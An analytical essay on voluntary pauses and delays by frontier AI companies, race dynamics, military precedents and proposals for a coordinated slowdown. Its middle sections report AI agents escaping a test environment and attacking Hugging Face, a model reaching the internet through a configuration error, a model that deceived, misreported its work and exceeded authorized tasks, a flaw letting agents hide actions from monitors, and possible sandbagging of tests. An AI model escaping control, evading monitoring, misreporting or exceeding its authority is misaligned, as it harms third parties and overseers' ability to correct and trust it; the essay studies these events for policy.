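In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published a small version and withheld the largest, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI acted before any harm occurred and used the nine months to look for abuse. But it had no commercial product to protect, and it went on building larger models. Two researchers from Brown University had published a model of the same size in August, so by then the delay was preventing very little.

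Anthropic gave up more in 2022. It finished training the first version of Claude that summer but did not release it, partly to run more safety tests and partly because a release might set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and within weeks became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that he suspected the decision had been right but did not find it clear-cut. No incident forced the delay, which held back the company's only product for more than half a year. However, nobody in the summer of 2022 knew how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic did not know how much it was giving up.

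On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had incorporated the AI company xAI earlier in March. No leading developer announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he was describing its plans and made no commitment.

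### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The letter's signatories had failed to get such a pledge from anyone. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but not for ordinary competition.

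Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, a Swedish article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how Anthropic's safety team warned days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Amodei told staff to take whatever time they needed to assess the risk. The model was less dangerous than the team had feared, and Anthropic released it in February 2025.

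OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about a model whose weights it planned to publish. InfoCom reported that Altman postponed the release indefinitely for more safety checks because the company could never take the model back once it was released. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president for research, called the model phenomenal but said the team needed more time to perfect it. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, less than four weeks after the postponement. Both safety and quality may have contributed to the delay, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much each mattered.

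The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the 2023 pledge. Transformer explained that month in *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If it had such a lead, it would still delay as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost the lead. The 2023 pledge applied even when a rival was close behind and pausing would have been most expensive. The 2026 version lets Anthropic go ahead in that situation, and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant.

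### The delays of 2026

Voluntary pauses became much more common after February, despite Transformer's headline. The table lists the main ones in the order the companies disclosed them.

| Announced | What the company held back | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic: general release of Mythos Preview | The model's skill at cyberattack | Open-ended |
| 20 July | OpenAI: staff access to a long-running model | New kinds of failure in internal use | Unclear; limited access has returned |
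| 18 August | OpenAI: RL training of models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The incident and Astra's possible cyberattack abilities | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments | Breaches by its own models | Several weeks |
| 15 September | Meta: release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
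| Late September | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A model's escape to the internet | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Never released; a successor came out on 17 November |
| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident | At least six weeks |

Most of these decisions followed something that had gone wrong, but Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview before outsiders had suffered any harm. The company still had some users for its best model, so restricting the release cost it less than withholding the model would have. OpenAI copied the approach in September, releasing GPT-6 Astra first to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the two releases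 and describes OpenAI as "striving to regain the initiative". A cautious release can therefore be part of a competitive plan.

In its July decision, OpenAI paused its employees' access to the long-running model whose failures its earlier tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it added monitoring of whole sequences of actions instead of single steps, and gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing. Few other cases in the table involve a pause in internal deployment.

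### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents were running without the usual guardrails because OpenAI had expected them to stay inside the test environment. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and it thought these agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored.

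Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so for at least a week nobody with the authority to stop the agents knew there was a reason to. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity more widely and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI says it fairly quickly restored a safer, more limited way of running code, then examined each remaining workload separately. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During the pause, staff attacked the company's research environments to find weaknesses and extended monitoring to more of the work.

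OpenAI held back larger RL runs for future versions of Astra for longer, while staff used smaller ones to learn how the model behaved. If the hold on the largest run began when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, it lasted just under six weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August a significant number of research workloads involving Astra or cyberattacks were still on hold until OpenAI met its new security standard. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

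Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its cyberattack abilities. That seems right for slowing development, but Mythos Preview was an earlier case of slowing release.

Some of OpenAI's conditions for restarting were concrete enough for an engineer to test. For example, an attacker or a model that gained control of one service should not be able to reach the internet through that service alone. OpenAI also required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, but did not say how strong the evidence had to be.

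After the pause ends, OpenAI will keep a new monitoring system that is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Fortune (2026) reports that if the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test. The staff on call do not have to prove that something is wrong, and the rule does not require them to wait for an executive. This is closer to the carrier sailor's duty to halt flight operations than anything in OpenAI's 2025 framework. But a lot can happen in the hour that these limits allow, and the monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, which can be misleading.

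### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again a month later, more briefly but across more of its work. A research model in training exploited a configuration error, gained limited internet access and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool-using work by its most capable models.

News reports give two dates for the model's escape. NDTV gives 2 September, while the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's own report, gives 20 September. The later date is almost certainly right. The news agency ANI quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause began on 20 September. If the model had escaped on 2 September, OpenAI would have let similar work continue for 18 days afterwards. NDTV's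 text came from a syndicated feed, and someone probably dropped a zero.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection for tasks such as logging, according to Business Standard. The agents also discovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses, and OpenAI reported it to the tool's maintainers. The company repaired what it found and improved its systems for monitoring and shutdown. It then said it knew of no remaining route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our ...", which does not rule out routes that take more skill to exploit.

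OpenAI restarted training under the ban on internet access, which still applies. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the models practise on a stored copy of web pages instead. OpenAI says it will restore broader access once its safeguards justify that. It has not said what improvements this would require, so outsiders cannot judge when it has met the condition.

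### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off and that this model "didn't quite meet the bar".

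This decision is a stronger example than OpenAI's two training pauses in most respects. Tests had revealed the problem before any customer used the model, and OpenAI gave up an upgrade to its flagship just before its annual developer conference. However, OpenAI might have held the model back even if nobody had called the problem a safety issue, because businesses do not want to pay for an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports the results.

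OpenAI appears not to have released GPT-6.1 Astra, even in limited form. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the model as scrapped and reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place on 17 November. Accounts that say GPT-6.1 Astra later had a limited release appear to confuse it with another model. OpenAI released other models numbered 6.1, including GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) covered on 27 October. The phased release of the original GPT-6 Astra in September may have added to the confusion.

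Customers therefore waited about seven weeks after the cancellation for a better Astra. In the meantime, OpenAI offered Terra to all ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers, among others, and set its API price at half that of its predecessor. Terra had also reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI said it had kept the protections it built for Astra, and that Terra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within its instructions. The higher standard kept one model off the market but did not much slow the rest of the product line.

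### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards) for several weeks. Earlier that month Anthropic had concluded in its risk report that its safeguards made a pause in development unnecessary. Presumably it did not regard stopping part of its training as such a pause.

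Meta and Google have disclosed less. Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026), and restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. It is unclear how far safety explains either decision, so neither belongs in the table.

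In the clearest case of a planned delay, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January to improve the protection of its model weights and the alignment of its models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he insisted the decision was not prompted by a security incident or a credible fear of one. The company had apparently mentioned the delay earlier. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, published after an Axios investigation of 24 November, reports that Anthropic had told Axios it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security.

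Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has been using the time to build restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, improving its training data, and checking whether important new training methods make models harder to monitor before it adopts them. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though that figure gives little indication of how many remain.

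The same day, Amodei announced a 14-day waiting period that would apply to each Anthropic model that "advances the frontier". Anthropic calls it an experiment. It is a shorter version of the legal speed limit he proposes for everyone, under which the minimum wait would be more than four times as long.

Neither measure stops Anthropic from selling or improving its existing models. The six-week delay applies to one future pretraining run, and most recent improvements have come from later stages of training, so the company could keep making progress while it waits.

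### What METR and Redwood Research confirmed

Outsiders have confirmed some of the incidents and some of the weaknesses behind them. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI models under control even if they are not aligned, published their own reports on the Hugging Face incident. The reports supported the account of what the agents had done and gave the public a version of events that did not come only from the company responsible.

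On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, which protect models in use. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs.

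Their work therefore supports OpenAI's claim that it had serious problems to fix, which is evidence that the pauses were more than symbolic. It does not show that OpenAI fixed those problems before restarting. OpenAI's assurance about production safeguards may not cover every weakness in the environments where models train. OpenAI itself decided that its repairs were good enough, with no equivalent of the Navy's independent recertification.

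Anthropic's delay may be easier to check because METR's embedded team could say publicly whether the company met its new standard before starting pretraining. However, the team could not make the company wait.

### What the delays cost

The best figure for a lasting loss from a safety measure comes from OpenAI, which estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, although the share varies greatly between tasks. At that rate, a company that had a fixed number of chips and monitored all its work would have 100/120 of its capacity left for the work itself, a loss of about 17 per cent. OpenAI monitors only part of its work, so its overall loss is smaller, but unlike the loss from a pause, it continues every day.

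The two pauses in OpenAI's training lasted 25 days in total, or about 7 per cent of a year, and neither was a complete halt. OpenAI says its new security standards took substantial engineering work and imposed "great cost and delays" on its research, but it gives no figure for the cost. The September exercise also used what Business Standard calls a vast amount of computing power, which OpenAI could otherwise have used to train models or serve customers.

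Anthropic's clearest sacrifice for safety is the reassignment of technical staff. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that handle RL, pretraining and running models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This second group is only about 2 per cent of the company's 5,300 employees, but it must be a larger share of those who know how to build a frontier model, and they are hard to replace.

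Lost revenue is much harder to establish. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission, but he gives no amount. A company that postpones a pretraining run can still use its chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. The loss comes when the new model reaches the market later than it otherwise would have. If that model would have brought in an extra $1 billion a month, a six-week delay would cost about $1.4 billion. It would cost more if customers signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime, and less if the safety work prevented an expensive accident.

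Delays can also help a company commercially, because appearing careful may make it easier to sell to banks and hospitals and to recruit staff. Amodei says Anthropic's responsible practices help it recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practices persuaded them, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in them. He regards this as a way of making the whole industry safer, and it may well be, but the recruiting advantage also offsets part of what Anthropic loses by being cautious.

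### Is six weeks a sacrifice?

Sceptics can point out that every training pause on the list lasted only weeks. OpenAI resumed training 11 days after a model escaped, whereas NASA did not launch another shuttle for almost two and a half years after the loss of *Columbia*. The comparison is harsh because the Hugging Face incident killed nobody, but the companies themselves say that a future model could do far more harm than the loss of a spacecraft.

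Amodei argues in his defence that six weeks is a long time in this industry. He puts the gap between leading American companies at a few months and the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay could use up almost half of that lead. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over a Chinese rival. Lotz notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

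This is a good answer to the complaint that the delay is too short to matter, provided that rivals keep working. OpenAI had stopped part of its own work twice since July, so Anthropic may have lost less ground than the length of the delay suggests. The answer also addresses how much the delay hurts Anthropic, not how much safer it makes anyone. Six weeks could set Anthropic back badly and still be too little time to solve the problem.

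*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control was widening dangerously fast. According to Business Today's summary, some of the employees believed their companies could still fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models altogether. The unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the ones on sale, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. If the concern is the unreleased models themselves, the decisions that count are those that slowed training or internal use. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and restricting Mythos Preview protected the public from those particular products, but the companies could still learn from the models and build the next ones.

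One might also suspect that the announcements serve the companies' interests. Amodei openly presents Anthropic's recent steps as showing that it believes in the laws he wants Congress to pass. On the day OpenAI announced its August pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance. Publicity can explain why a company announces a delay, but not why it would stop a large training run or cancel its flagship's upgrade when a blog post about its values would have cost less.

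In thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term. He says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see. His stronger objection concerns a possible future delay. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build it safely, or of how he would discover that he was wrong and then stop. A company that has never said what evidence would make it stop can continue indefinitely without breaking such a promise.

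Anthropic's new standard for pretraining is a narrower and more testable promise, because the company can be checked against it in January. If it has not met the standard and a rival has caught up by then, the policy it adopted in February would allow it to begin training anyway.

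## Why is it hard to stop alone, and how have armed forces done it?

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to someone less careful. Anthropic's rule about its lead responds to this risk, though it can look like an excuse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of the problem.

### The race model

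In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ. Each also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Everyone faces this risk, and the losers' precautions do nothing to reduce it.

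Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams do not care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But with n teams it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

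s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. Safety rises with µ, because a team gains little by skimping on precautions when differences in skill are large.

Armstrong and his colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

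| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, teams are always safest when they don't know how strong they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

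More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is large. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2.1 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five.

The model covers one race with one winner and leaves out customers, who may reject an unreliable product. The only information it considers is what teams know about capabilities, but a joint slowdown requires teams to know about one another's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues do note that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder.

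### A six-week delay with a rival close behind

When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to the maximum of 1. A smaller lead therefore leaves less room for precautions.

A six-week delay like Anthropic's, which uses nearly half of a three-month lead, would wipe out a one-month lead and leave the company more than a week and a half behind. If the rival also waited six weeks, neither lead would change. (This assumes that a delay stops all progress, which Anthropic's does not.)

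Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem of stopping alone as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both cooperated than if both refused.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can try to avoid the dilemma by promising restraint only under stated conditions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

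The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July contains three such promises. First, Anthropic will delay while it holds a significant lead, but only if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. Third, it will make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but will not necessarily delay.

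The first promise takes effect only when Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead, but it ends if Anthropic merely stops believing so. No promise covers the most dangerous case, in which a careless rival is level or ahead. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

The standard for "highly capable" is also demanding. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress has doubled, plausibly in part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's November finding that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before comes close to meeting the second test. It is unclear whether Anthropic thinks the test has been met.

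Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### Four military stops

Armed forces have given up dangerous weapons and practices while a rival kept its own.

| What stopped | Who ordered it | Earlier warnings | Substitute | Main cost |
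|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights with nuclear weapons on airborne alert, 1968 | The Pentagon | Crashes from 1961 | Missiles, submarines and bombers on the ground | Armed bombers that a surprise attack could not catch on the runway |
| SRAM-A missiles on alert bombers, 1990 | Defense Secretary Dick Cheney | From 1974 | Bombs and cruise missiles | A quick way to destroy air defences |
| V-22 Osprey flights, December 2023 to March 2024 | Naval Air Systems Command | Clutch faults from 2010 | Older aircraft, for some tasks | Three months of flying by about 400 aircraft |
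| Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961 | The American, Soviet and British leaders | Fallout from 1954 | Laboratory work and calculation | Almost three years of test results |

In the 1960s Strategic Air Command kept B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock. One broke up over Goldsboro in 1961. In January 1966 another collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain. Seven airmen died, plutonium contaminated farmland, and the Navy took about 80 days to recover a bomb from the sea. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted to end the flights, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected and the two sides compromised on fewer flights. The day after the Thule crash in January 1968, the Pentagon took the nuclear weapons off the aircraft. By then the United States had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines, so it gave up little of its ability to retaliate, but the decision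 still came seven years after Goldsboro.

The SRAM-A was a short-range nuclear missile that bombers carried while they stood ready on the ground. A fire could have set off its conventional explosive and scattered plutonium. Sandia's managers urged the government in 1974 to refit or retire older weapons. In September 1980 a loaded B-52 burned for hours at Grand Forks in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. Cheney removed the missiles from alert bombers in June 1990, 16 years after Sandia's warning. He did so after press reports about the danger and six months before the Drell panel reported. The Cold War was ending, and the bombers kept other weapons that could substitute for the missiles.

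The Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. On 29 November 2023 one crashed off Japan and killed all eight people on board. A week later Naval Air Systems Command, which certifies that the Navy's aircraft are fit to fly, grounded the whole fleet. During the grounding the Navy supplied its carriers with old C-2 transport planes, but the Marines had no other aircraft that matched the Osprey's range and could land vertically. Flights resumed on 8 March 2024 with new inspections and limits, although officials said they knew which part had failed but not why. Investigators later traced the crash partly to a cracked gear and criticised the programme office for not sharing enough of what it knew about gearbox risks. A separate clutch fault had caused problems since 2010, including a crash that killed five Marines in 2022.

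In these three cases, one government could stop without asking its rivals because it needed only enough forces to deter or fight them, and it still had enough after stopping. An extra Soviet missile did not make an American one useless. A company that wants to be first has to stay ahead of its rivals, so these stops are weak evidence that it could stop alone and still achieve its aim.

The nuclear test moratorium is a closer parallel, because each side feared that the other would learn more by continuing. Fallout from the Castle Bravo test had caused worldwide protest in 1954. In March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced a halt. President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin in Geneva, if the Soviet Union stopped too. Britain joined, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November.

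No treaty bound any of the countries to the test moratorium. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. The moratorium also made some safety work harder, because American weapon designers who worried that some bombs were not one-point safe used small experiments with almost no nuclear yield instead of full tests.

At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a weapon the next day. It had prepared in secret during the moratorium, and it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States, which had not made similar preparations, resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962. Preparing in advance therefore gave the Soviet Union a lead of months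 in atmospheric testing.

The 1963 treaty covered fewer kinds of nuclear test but lasted longer. It banned tests that countries could detect from far away, which were those in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small one from an earthquake.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

AI developers have not made even the kind of promises made in 1958. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives.

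The letter warns that once AI automates AI research, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the results. It says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Unlike the open letter of March 2023, it does not call for a pause.

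*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reports 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind on the first evening. These were about 10, 3 and 2 per cent of each company's staff, based on rough LinkedIn figures. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was absent.

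The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagree with one another. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks an indefinite ban on AI development may be needed soon, while a colleague who signed as viemccoy opposes stopping and promises to fight a permanent pause. They could sign the same text because it calls only for the ability to slow down.

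Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the letter plays down the danger. He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, someone would close it at once. Mowshowitz considers the letter's vagueness an acceptable tradeoff for so many signatures. But the letter does not specify what evidence should trigger a slowdown, which is the hardest question.

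Under an earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer would pause if tests showed that its model had sufficiently dangerous abilities, and others doing similar work would pause too. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that a company should pause its own development after such a result, though agreeing to pause because of a competitor's result is a larger step.

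### How a joint slowdown might work

On 3 September the main sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for governments. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls for a framework that outsiders can verify, but leaves the terms to the companies.

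AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in about a week after the letter, is much more specific. It offers four tentative options for American regulation, and recommends starting with the simplest:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, which would leave none for training new ones.
2. **Fixed shares of computing power.** At least 70 per cent, for example, would serve customers and 25 per cent would go to safety research, leaving 5 per cent to make models more capable.
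3. **A time lag.** Companies could use AI for AI research only if it had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum.

Safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, so under the second option companies would have to publish the code and results from their safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for the computing power and give the benefit to its competitors. The drawback of a fixed share is that most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. The paper favors having it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety work.

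The time lag is similar to Amodei's speed limit but at least three times as long. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind American ones, so if American researchers had to work with a nine-month lag, Chinese laboratories without such a rule might have equally good tools.

A limit on risk best matches the purpose of a slowdown. A company could be allowed to go faster if it made its methods safer. The paper's example is a maximum risk of about 1 per cent a month for each company. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42 per cent. The monthly figure alone is more than 3,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. The paper calls the threshold enormously high, but in its example going at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk. It also warns that a hostile government could abuse subjective risk estimates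 to punish one company, whereas fixed shares would apply to every company. The August 2026 court ruling on the Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic gives American companies reason to take that warning seriously.

### Competition law

If AI companies agreed to slow down without legislation, they might violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law gives some joint research partial protection.

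European regulators have already punished companies for agreeing to hold back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the carmakers had not fixed prices. An agreement to slow down AI would have a better purpose, but it would also hold back a technology.

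In September, Amodei asked for a waiver to let frontier companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

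The phrase "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects that regulation plus an antitrust exemption would protect large companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

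The critics are right about much of what companies need to share. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 federal statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Companies could probably exchange details of model weaknesses, misuse and incidents in the same way. Each company may also slow its own work. An agreement on training investment or release dates is riskier, and guidance from federal agencies would not prevent private lawsuits. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. A law that slowed every developer would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

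### Verification, Washington and Beijing

A participant in any joint slowdown could prepare in secret, which is what ended the test moratorium. Within the United States, the AI Futures Project would give auditors access like an employee's so they could see what each company's chips were doing. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh. It would also stop companies from buying AI-generated data, because a company could otherwise pay an outside firm to do part of its training work and call this serving a customer. A company might also train a model to do badly on tests of research ability, so auditors would have to check the training itself for signs of this.

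Verification between countries is harder. Satellites can find a very large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Like an underground nuclear test, AI training would probably require inspectors or monitoring equipment on site to verify. A first agreement might therefore cover only the largest data centres, as the 1963 treaty covered only the tests that others could detect. It would not cover better training methods, which need no new buildings.

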